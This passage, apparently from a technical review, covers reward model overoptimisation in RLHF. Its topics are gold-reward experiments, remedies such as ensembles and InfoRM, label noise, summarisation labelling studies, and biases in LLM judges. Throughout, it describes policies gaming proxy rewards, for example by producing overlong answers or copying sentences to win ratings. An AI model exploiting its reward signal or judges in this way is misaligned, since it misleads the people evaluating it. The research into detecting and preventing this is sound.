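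With a KL penalty, PPO achieved a higher learned reward at a given K but no higher gold reward. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more generally, comparing methods by learned reward at equal K can make a method look better when its gold reward has not improved.

Noise accounts for part of the shortfall. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, and that the gold reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high learned reward then favors responses with positive errors as well as good responses. A response that scores two units above average on the learned reward is, on average, only one unit above average on the gold reward.

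Such noise reduces the gain but cannot make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from responses unlike those used to train the learned model. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the model may score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy may then produce answers far longer than any in those pairs. The team had seen optimised policies produce overlong answers in other experiments with the same prompts.

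The gold model supplied all the labels, so the experiment has no label error, and the overoptimisation comes from the learned model's failure to reproduce the gold model everywhere. Training on human labels would add any mismatch between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues name the absence of this mismatch as their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. The learned and gold models were both GPT-3 models with an added output layer, so they could easily share mistakes. Each limitation suggests that overoptimisation could begin earlier with human preferences than these curves indicate.

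### Testing remedies for overoptimisation

The gold-model design makes remedies easy to test, because researchers can see whether the gold reward still falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues rebuilt the design with public models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, as the gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They fitted five learned reward models to the same labels, changing only the random seed, and combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two methods are cautious, because a response scores well only if no model rates it poorly (lowest score) or if the models broadly agree (penalized mean).

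With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious method showed any overoptimisation. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single models. When the team mislabelled 25% of the training pairs, the advantage grew to as much as 75%, although the plain mean now overoptimised. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it until the team added a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did so without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and performed considerably worse as a result.

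These percentages compare results at the end of a fixed budget, by which point a single model may be well past its peak. Some of the advantage therefore comes from not having to know when to stop. This is still useful in practice, because developers who train on human labels have no gold reward they can use to detect when the peak has passed.

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the reward model from relying on incidental features that a policy could exploit. They trained it to compress each response into a representation that keeps the information that predicts the label and discards the rest. In PPO runs with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a learned reward model of the same size, the standard reward model showed the usual rise and fall in gold reward, and mislabelling 25% of the pairs made it much less stable. With InfoRM, the gold and learned rewards rose together,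 both with and without the mislabelled pairs.

The remedies in both studies address errors that the learned model makes in reproducing its labeller's judgments. Neither remedy can correct the labeller's own errors, and the experimental design would not reveal such a correction, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, deliberately created a mismatch between the proxy and gold rewards. They wrote the proxy reward formulas by hand instead of fitting a reward model, and used a public 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Their simplest formula was the number of words in the response divided by 100. The gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps of PPO and then fell steadily, while the responses kept getting longer.

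Multiplying length by a penalty for repetition made the fall much smaller. Adding a measure of the response's relevance to the query made the gold reward rise fairly reliably. For questions with a fixed answer, the final version rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead of length. With this version, the gold reward rose throughout training on prompts from both HH and a second dataset.

The length result disagrees with earlier work by Singhal and colleagues (2023), who found that rewarding length reproduces much of the gain from RLHF. Kim and Seo suggest that the results differ because of the amount of training, since the earlier runs stopped after at most 400 steps. Those runs could therefore have ended while length was still a good proxy. The gold model adds some uncertainty because its developers trained it on AI-generated preferences. The curves show when that model stops giving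 longer answers higher scores, but people may stop preferring longer answers at an earlier or later point.

### Reward model accuracy and simulated raters

Developers usually judge a learned reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it ranks the preferred response higher. To find out whether accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy, they would have to train a policy against each reward model and have people score the results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used gold models in place of people. They trained ten reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped at random. They then used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as learned reward models, which gave 90 combinations.

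For each combination, they measured the learned model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, counting the gold model's preferences as correct. They then optimised a policy against the learned model and divided the policy's gain in gold reward by the gain from optimising against the gold model directly. A ratio of 1 means the learned model was as good a target as the gold model.

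Accuracy and this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained against similarly accurate reward models could differ considerably. Accuracy was more informative for PPO when the test pairs compared a highly ranked response with a middling one, and for best-of-n when they compared a middling response with a poor one. PPO changes the policy more, so it depends more on whether the learned model can rank the best responses. This fits the theoretical point that agreement on ordinary responses can hide disagreement on the few that optimisation favours.

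Wen and colleagues also found that testing the reward model on more responses per prompt improved the prediction, even when they held the number of annotations constant. Using responses from the policy they were about to optimise did not consistently improve it. One limitation is that all ten reward models shared a base model and differed in how many labels the team had flipped at random. Reward models in practice also differ in their systematic biases, and two models can have equal accuracy while one is much easier to exploit. The correlations could well be lower among models with different biases.

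In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a simulated rater to test how much the choice of comparisons can reduce the number of labels needed. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The team converted the rater's scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities and drew each choice at random from them, so the same pair of responses could get different labels and the higher-scoring response was not always chosen.

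The baseline collects all its comparisons from the starting policy, fits a reward model and then trains the policy. The new method updates both models after every 64 choices. For each prompt it generates 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model estimate how likely each response is to beat each of the others. The method sends the rater the pair for which these networks' estimates differ most. In one example, the task was to label a comment positive or negative. The method chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

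Earlier methods that updated continually tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched the win rate that the baseline reached with 200,000.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices, meaning that the baseline would need a billion to match the new method. This projection extends two fitted curves far beyond the data, since a billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 choices at which the team compared the baseline with the new method. The tenfold saving was measured, but the same simulated rater supplied the choices and scored the policies. That rater also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the learner assumed. Human raters disagree with one another and may change their standards, and pairs that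 are informative about one consistent rater may be less informative about a mixed group. The team chose a simulated rater much larger than the policy so that the rater's choices would be hard to imitate, which makes some saving with human raters more plausible but doesn't establish its size.

The gold reward models in these studies differ in how they relate to the reward that the policy optimises:

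| Study | Gold reward model | Where the optimised reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, from InstructGPT | Gold model's labels, higher score always wins |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B, trained on human preferences | Gold model's labels, with and without 25% errors |
| Miao and colleagues | 7B, based on Vicuna | Gold model's labels, with and without 25% errors |
| Kim and Seo | 34B, trained on AI preferences | Formulas written by hand |
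| Wen and colleagues | Each of ten 8B models in turn | Training data with a different share of flipped labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Choices drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities |

### Label errors at a chosen rate

Coste et al. and Miao et al. deliberately mislabelled a quarter of their pairs because human annotators often disagree. Coste et al. put typical agreement at 60% to 75%. The experimenter can set the error rate and measure its effect in these experiments, whereas nobody knows which labels are wrong in real data.

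The effect of random flips is easy to calculate. If a share p of labels would favour one response, and each label has a probability ε of being flipped, the share after flipping is

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

As long as ε is below one half, the response that was ahead stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. With ε at 0.25, a 60% majority becomes 55% and a unanimous choice becomes 75%. The margin halves, so it takes about four times as many labels to detect which of two closely matched responses is ahead. At the 40% error rate that Xia and colleagues used, it takes about 25 times as many. A developer who knows ε can undo the shrinkage by computing p = (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and training losses for noisy labels can include the same correction. Random flips therefore mean that a learner needs more labels, but with enough data it would reach the same conclusions.

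Human inconsistency differs from random flips, which affect obvious choices as often as close ones. Ziegler and colleagues found their labelling questions most ambiguous when the outputs were similar. If the gold model always prefers the higher score, flipping 25% of its labels makes every pair look like a 75–25 choice, however far apart the scores are. For an isolated pair, the reward gap that best fits the labels drops from infinity to 1.1. Adding noise in this way therefore makes the labels less reliable, but it also removes the infinite gaps that can make DPO's KL penalty ineffective. A test that compares a method with and without flips measures the combined effect.

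The omission of systematic bias is more serious. Suppose the longer response is better in three quarters of all pairs, and raters always choose the longer one. A quarter of the labels are wrong, the same rate as in the flipped datasets, but these errors follow a rule that a reward model can learn, and more labels only reinforce that rule. An ensemble would not help, since all its members would learn the same rule and agree. InfoRM's compression would not help either, because it keeps whatever predicts the labels. The policy would end up optimising something close to Kim and Seo's length reward, which worked at first but then lowered the gold reward.

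An experimenter could build this kind of bias into a controlled test as easily as random flips, by making the error rate depend on length, tone or formatting. The result would show how well a method performs under that bias. Choosing biases of realistic kinds and strengths still requires data from people.

### Groups with preferences set by design

Researchers who control the labels can also study disagreement between groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) divides simulated annotators on the IMDb task into a majority that prefers positive reviews and a minority that prefers concise ones. This setup comes from an earlier study of MaxMin-RLHF, a method that fits a separate reward model to each group's labels and then trains the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

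Mukherjee and colleagues varied the size of the minority and compared MaxMin-RLHF with a policy that knew both groups' true rewards. As the minority shrank, MaxMin-RLHF served it worse and fell far behind the comparison policy. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the annotators. MaxMin-RLHF is designed to protect the minority, but it had too few of the minority's labels to learn what the minority wanted.

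The comparison policy makes this diagnosis possible. It had the true rewards and did much better under the same conflict, so most of the minority's loss must have come from learning the rewards badly, rather than from the difficulty of pleasing both groups with a single policy. Experiments with human annotators have no such policy to compare against.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose to fix this by learning part of the reward model from everyone's labels. All groups share one layer, which picks out a small number of traits that people may care about, and each group has its own weights on those traits. The minority's labels then have to determine only a few weights. In theory, the error in the estimated rewards shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whereas in MaxMin-RLHF it depends on the size of each group. They report gains in win rate of up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF on sentiment, mathematical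 reasoning and single-turn dialogue.

The designed groups are easier to satisfy than many real ones. The analysis assumes that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, though a clustering step can estimate this. Everyone within a group has the same underlying reward. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, so their preferences compete but don't directly contradict each other. The shared layer helps only when groups have traits in common; otherwise, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

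## Summarisation with human labels

In the controlled experiments, a classifier or a gold reward model did the labelling. In summarisation, people do it, but their task is easier than judging responses to most requests users make of an assistant, because the source text limits what a good summary can be. A labeller can check each statement in a summary against the post and count anything unsupported as an error, but has no comparable reference when judging relationship advice.

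The source text does not settle every choice between summaries, though. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a post by a bride who has no mother to go dress shopping with. She worries that this will make her cry while shopping and that she will offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of the post but said she had a doubt about trying on dresses, which she never stated. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. The team picked this pair because it was hard. They consider deciding what makes a good summary fairly straightforward, compared with tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave.

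### Labellers who rewarded copying

Besides their sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation policies on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. Labellers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each text and picked the best of four summaries. The team collected 60,000 of these choices per dataset while training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO, and refitted the reward model as the choices came in. For testing, they summarised 1,024 texts from each dataset and had three labellers vote on each comparison.

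| | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy beats human reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Trained policy beats model fine-tuned on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Trained policy beats the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences beat human reference summary | 97% | 89% |
| How often the trained policy copies whole sentences | 71% | 98% |

Majority votes exaggerate such figures somewhat. If each labeller independently had an 88% chance of preferring the policy's summary, the majority would prefer it 96% of the time. The policy, a small model from 2019, had mostly learned to copy sentences, and it lost to a rule that copies the first three. Yet even after allowing for the majority vote, the first row alone would suggest that the policy summarised far better than people.

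The model copied sentences selectively. On TL;DR, 28% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 also skipped these openings before any training on preferences, so the human labels may not have caused this behaviour.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labellers to penalise false statements and redundancy, but not copying. When they checked 30 summaries per dataset themselves, they found that 26 of the policy's summaries were accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail. The counts for the model fine-tuned on reference summaries were 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. On this evidence, labellers had good reason to prefer the copied sentences to that model's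 paraphrases.

Labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, which accuracy does not explain. The second explanation is that some labellers used copying as a shortcut for judging summaries. It takes seconds to see that a sentence comes straight from the text, and much longer to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful and covers the main points. The team failed to catch this in time, partly because labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived.

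The agreement rates fit the second explanation. When picking the best of four TL;DR summaries, two of the authors agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper's main text gives the agreement between authors and labellers as 46%, but a table in the appendix gives 46% for two labellers and 38%, plus or minus 5 points, for an author and a labeller. Either way, the labellers were applying a different standard from the authors. If the table is right, the labellers also agreed with one another more than with the authors. This would be expected if many of them used the same shortcut, but the margin of error makes it weak evidence.

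This is label error, because the policy learned to write summaries the labellers preferred, but the labellers were not rewarding what the researchers wanted. The problem did not show in the human win rates because labellers from the same pool, following the same instructions, both provided the training labels and judged the final summaries. Ziegler and colleagues found it by measuring how much the summaries copied from the source text.

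### Closer work with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, tried to bring what labellers rewarded into line with what researchers wanted. They stopped collecting labels during training and instead sent labellers large batches of pairs of summaries, retraining on all the labels collected so far before preparing each new batch. This gave them time to check the labels.

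The researchers also worked with the labellers much more closely. Paid training taught recruits which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. About 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement. They discussed difficult cases in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

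On one set of pairs of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% with two options, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from four-way choices. But labellers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed among themselves, which had not been true before. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. A majority of three labellers agreed with the researchers more often than one labeller did, but the team usually bought a single label per pair to cover more pairs.

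The team collected 64,832 comparisons, fitted reward models to them, and used PPO to train GPT-3-style policies, starting from models already fine-tuned on reference summaries. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human references 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%.

The policies wrote longer summaries than the reference writers, and labellers tended to favour length. To adjust for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal lengths. The adjustment lowered the policies' win rates by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. That policy also copied slightly less from the post than the fine-tuned model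 of the same size, with 46% of its word pairs matching the post in order.

The experiment does not show whether comparisons are the best use of labellers' time. The team spent thousands of labeller hours on comparisons and could not afford an equally expensive set of good human-written summaries for a model to imitate.

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for length cut the lead to 5.68 against 5.54. The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references are "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who have already seen the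 headline. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers may therefore have been partly right to prefer copied sentences on CNN/Daily Mail.

The two groups of labellers judged TL;DR summaries differently. The earlier group preferred the first three sentences of a post to the reference summary 97% of the time, while simple copying did poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers. Better references probably explain some of the difference, since Stiennon and colleagues kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and found that very short ones were usually poor. The labellers' standards probably explain much of the rest. Two projects can therefore both use human labels on the same kind of Reddit post and still reward different things.

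### Word overlap as a proxy

Before researchers trained models on preferences, they usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE is easy to compute and repeatable, but a good choice does not raise the score if the reference writer did not make it too. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, a man posts about preparing for his first date, a trip to the beach. Their policy's summary mentioned that the couple would cycle there. The man's own summary, which serves as the reference, did not, so this detail adds nothing to the ROUGE score.

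In Ziegler and colleagues' earlier experiment, the model fine-tuned on reference summaries had higher average ROUGE scores than the copying policy on both datasets, but labellers preferred the copying policy by a wide margin. Neither measure was reliable. On TL;DR, the model with the higher ROUGE score wrote accurate summaries 8 times out of 30, and the policy labellers preferred mostly copied.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary their labellers preferred from a pair. The rate was about 57% for summaries from models fine-tuned on references, but only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the policy trained on human feedback. Labellers also found the latter pairs hard to judge, and two labellers agreed only about 60% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of these pairs, so a reward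 model could learn differences between the summaries that ROUGE did not capture.

The team also used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 summaries of each post, to optimise directly for ROUGE and, separately, for their reward models' scores. Labellers compared the results with the references. Quality peaked after less optimisation and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, then declined faster. ROUGE was mildly informative about the quality of ordinary summaries but a poor target for optimisation, as the theory of proxy rewards would suggest.

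### Overoptimisation with human raters

The learned reward models had limits as well. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The most extreme policy reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats, whereas the team's final policies stopped at 14 and 18.

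Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall with a gold reward model in place of human scorers. The agreement supports using gold models to study overoptimisation, at least for the general shape of the curve. It does not show whether the decline begins at the same K, since the two projects used different tasks and reward models.

Some of the reward models' errors were easy to find. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only about 65% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. The team also added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. The smaller model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger model usually scored the original higher. The smaller model had probably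 learned that good summaries end this way, because around two thirds of the dataset consists of posts about relationships, many of them requests for advice.

### DPO and PPO on posts and news

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO-trained and PPO-trained versions of GPT-J on TL;DR. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human references about 61% of the time and the PPO model's about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At high temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J before fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-n. Fine-tuning only on the preferred summaries brought little improvement, so the rejected summaries seem to have provided much of the useful information.

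DPO had also beaten PPO on IMDb, so in this case the ranking from classifier labels held with human labels. A small human study of the summaries also favoured DPO. However, the same team ran PPO on both tasks, so a weakness in their setup could have affected both results. The TL;DR comparison also uses each method's best temperature, whereas the IMDb one compares rewards at equal KL divergence.

DPO's 61%, as judged by GPT-4, happens to equal the figure that Stiennon and colleagues' smaller policy got from human judges. PPO did worse here than in the earlier project, where a policy of similar size won about 65% even after the adjustment for length. It is hard to say why, because the judge, the reward model and the PPO implementation had all changed.

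Rafailov and colleagues then gave the two Reddit-trained policies news articles from CNN/Daily Mail without further training. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the references in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its lead on a kind of text that neither policy had been trained on, without the extra unlabelled Reddit posts that PPO had used.

The win rates below 50% are harder to interpret. GPT-4 usually preferred the news highlights to both policies' summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues had found serious flaws in some of those highlights. Their own Reddit-trained policy scored 5.25 on news, not far below the highlights' 5.54, with summaries little more than half as long. A judge that rewards coverage could therefore mark down any policy that had learned to write Reddit-length summaries. The gap between DPO and PPO is better evidence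 because both were compared with the same highlights, but it relies on GPT-4's judgments alone.

### TL;DR in 2026

Researchers still train on TL;DR, but the human references have become an easy baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that leaves a model's weights alone and adjusts some of its internal activations as it writes. They measured win rates against the references on 512 posts:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | Activation method, better of two versions |
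|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 44% | 62% | 62% |
| LION-Llama-3-8B | 71% | 85% | 83% |

Before any preference training, the newer model, LION-Llama-3-8B, beat the references 71% of the time, more often than GPT-J did after DPO. With 512 posts, sampling error alone is about two percentage points for each figure, so neither row shows a clear difference between DPO and the activation method. Zhang and colleagues can conclude that their method comes close to DPO at summarising Reddit posts, but their figures do not show whether it would also do so for open-ended requests.

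A win rate against reference summaries depends heavily on who wrote them and how much care they took, so an 85% win rate over the posters' own summaries does not mean that the model summarises better than a careful person. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd workers preferred human summaries to those of five current models in 66% to 90% of comparisons, across five datasets. Model judges gave similar results. Human summaries were more informative and faithful, while several models matched or slightly exceeded them on coherence and conciseness.

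The labels may be the more lasting resource. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses Stiennon and colleagues' full release to test a statistical model of how people choose. After some exclusions, the data include about 177,000 human comparisons of summaries from 81 sources. Some pairs come from the same policy, and others come from different models or from people. This variety lets researchers study human choice without training a policy or relying on a model judge.

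Human labels are not always the best training signal, even for summaries. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) replaced them with preferences computed from several automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. This improved factual consistency more than RLHF on human-labelled data did, and overall quality compared well with the reference summaries. The improvement was also evaluated with automatic measures of consistency, which favours the method trained on such measures. Still, the result is plausible because a person choosing between two summaries weighs accuracy against coverage and style, as the labellers of the bride's post had to, and a single preference label does not record how much accuracy counted.

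## Model judges in place of human raters

Language models usually score the policies trained on TL;DR and HH, so the published win rates depend on how closely the judge's choices match those people would make.

### From verdicts to a win rate

For each test prompt, researchers take one response from the trained policy and one from a baseline, such as the human-preferred response in the dataset. They put the prompt, both responses and a question into a template. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful. GPT-4 had to compare the two in one sentence and then write "A" or "B" on a new line. Only that letter is used to calculate the win rate, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

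Judges often favour a response because of its position, first or second, so Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order for every comparison. Random order stops this position bias from helping one method, but the bias still pulls win rates toward 50%, which makes methods look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge picks the first response in 38% of comparisons regardless of content, and judges the rest on merit. A policy that would win 70% of comparisons judged on merit will win about 62% overall, because the verdicts based on position split evenly between the two policies. Researchers can measure position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments needed.

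### The human study behind the DPO win rates

To check GPT-4 as a judge, Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They used the judgments of 24 people, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates in technical subjects, who each saw 25 pairs. Each pair contained a summary from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, and one from DPO, the fine-tuned model before preference training, or PPO at temperature 1, its worst setting. Two people judged each pair involving DPO or PPO at temperature 1, and one person judged each of the other pairs.

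GPT-4 judged each pair of summaries with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points. The volunteers answered the same question. The concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details and is "both precise and concise".

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | Fine-tuned model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
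| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | – | 87% |

The wording of the prompt decided whether DPO or PPO won. With about 150 pairs, the standard error is around 4 points, so neither 47% nor 54% is clearly different from an even split. The 58% from human raters is about two standard errors above 50%, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that people preferred DPO.

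Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main TL;DR results because it generally gave win rates closer to the human ones. They had noticed that with the simple prompt GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. One of PPO's sample summaries, for instance, repeats the question of what the poster can do after university to make their parents happy. The choice of prompt is defensible, but it also favoured their own method, and they had no separate set of human judgments to test the chosen prompt on. GPT-4 also came closer to the human judgments when given a different question from the one people answered, so the added wording corrected for its preferences in summaries.

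On the DPO pairing, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more often with the simple prompt (70%) than with the concise one (67%). Choosing a prompt by agreement rate would therefore have favored the simple one, although its win rate was further from the human win rate. A win rate is accurate when the disagreements cancel out. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 and a person disagreed on 30% of judgments. DPO's win rate was 11 points too low, so the person must have chosen DPO while GPT-4 chose PPO in about 20.5% of judgments, and the reverse must have happened in about 9.5%. With the concise prompt, they disagreed on 33% of judgments, but the split was about 18.5% to 14.5%, so most of the errors cancelled.

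Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable stand-in for human raters because it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. A good judge might agree with people more often than that. If two raters agree 65% of the time, a judge that always picked the summary most people prefer could agree with a single rater up to 77% of the time. Its agreement would be as low as 65% only if every pair either had a unanimous winner or split people evenly. The study collected too few judgments per pair to show which figure is closer to what such a judge would achieve.

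GPT-4 ranked the three alternatives in the same order as people did, and it agreed with them most often when one summary was clearly worse. Its win rates were less reliable. Even with the concise prompt, it gave the fine-tuned model a 32% win rate, while people gave it 43%, so it exaggerated the benefit of preference training.

No human study checked the dialogue prompt, which didn't mention concision and so resembles the simple prompt that had led GPT-4 to misjudge DPO and PPO on summaries. GPT-4's verdicts were poor in some of the paper's examples. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred response, "11", calling it direct and accurate. GPT-4 also praised the detail in a long DPO response about the civil rights movement, although the response claimed that African Americans were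 the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time. These examples were selected, so they are little evidence of how often such errors occur, but a study of summaries would be unlikely to uncover them.

### Length bias

A judge's preference for long responses does the most harm when the policy has learned to write long ones. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that human raters in HH favoured longer responses only slightly. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a tiny difference compared with the standard deviation of about 74. On TL;DR the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet models trained on these labels with DPO wrote responses about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than typical responses in the training data.

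The policy probably writes longer responses because it extends a slight preference for length in the training pairs to lengths at which nobody has compared responses. Gao and colleagues explained overoptimisation in the same way. DPO learns only from existing pairs, so no new label can correct the mistake. A weaker KL penalty led to longer responses. If the judge also favours longer responses, the win rate will rise even though people might not prefer them.

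Park and colleagues changed the DPO loss to discourage this:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and α sets the strength of the penalty. The policy learns less from a pair when the preferred response is the longer one, because the extra term already explains part of the preference, and more when it is the shorter one. The extra term corresponds to subtracting α from the reward for every token.

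The penalty made responses considerably shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate on either dataset, as judged by GPT-4. The team also compared policies whose responses were equally long. Policies with a length penalty and a weak KL penalty had win rates close to 20% better on HH and 15% better on TL;DR than policies that gave short responses because a strong KL penalty kept them near the reference policy. So preference training had improved the responses in ways other than length. GPT-4 was still the judge, but matching the lengths removes the most obvious source of error, a bias toward longer responses.

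When responses differ in length, researchers can estimate the win rate a method would have had at equal length. Suppose a new method's response is longer than the baseline's in 80% of comparisons, and the method wins 70% of those and 40% of the rest. Its raw win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. If its response had been longer in only half the comparisons, its win rate would have been 55%, so length accounts for 9 of the 14 points by which it exceeded 50%. Researchers usually make this adjustment with a regression, much as Stiennon and colleagues did with human choices.

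A length-controlled win rate can overcorrect. Some responses are longer because they answer more of the question, and people may prefer them for that reason. The adjustment removes this advantage along with the judge's bias toward length, because it uses only the judge's verdicts and the lengths. To separate the two, researchers would need people's choices on the same pairs.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares a new training method with DPO and several variants, using length-controlled win rates on 200 HH prompts. Two judges, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, both ranked the new method ahead. Its responses were shorter than its competitors', so verbosity is unlikely to explain the result. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the judges' agreement as evidence against judge bias, but this evidence is weaker because two language models can share a preference that people lack.

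Others try to remove the bias from the judge itself. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) identifies directions in the internal activations of open-weight models that correspond to position and length bias, and uses them to switch the biases off. The paper acknowledges that someone could also use these directions to make a judge more biased.

### How well current judges agree with people

The usual justification for model judges comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time (as recounted in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated the test with 21 judges, the newest from March 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a standard test of chat models with expert human verdicts, and JudgeBench, where one response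 is objectively correct.

| Judge | Released | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | κ with people (MT-Bench) | Correct verdicts (JudgeBench) | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 80.9% | 0.40 | 67.6% | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.192 |
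| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.083 |

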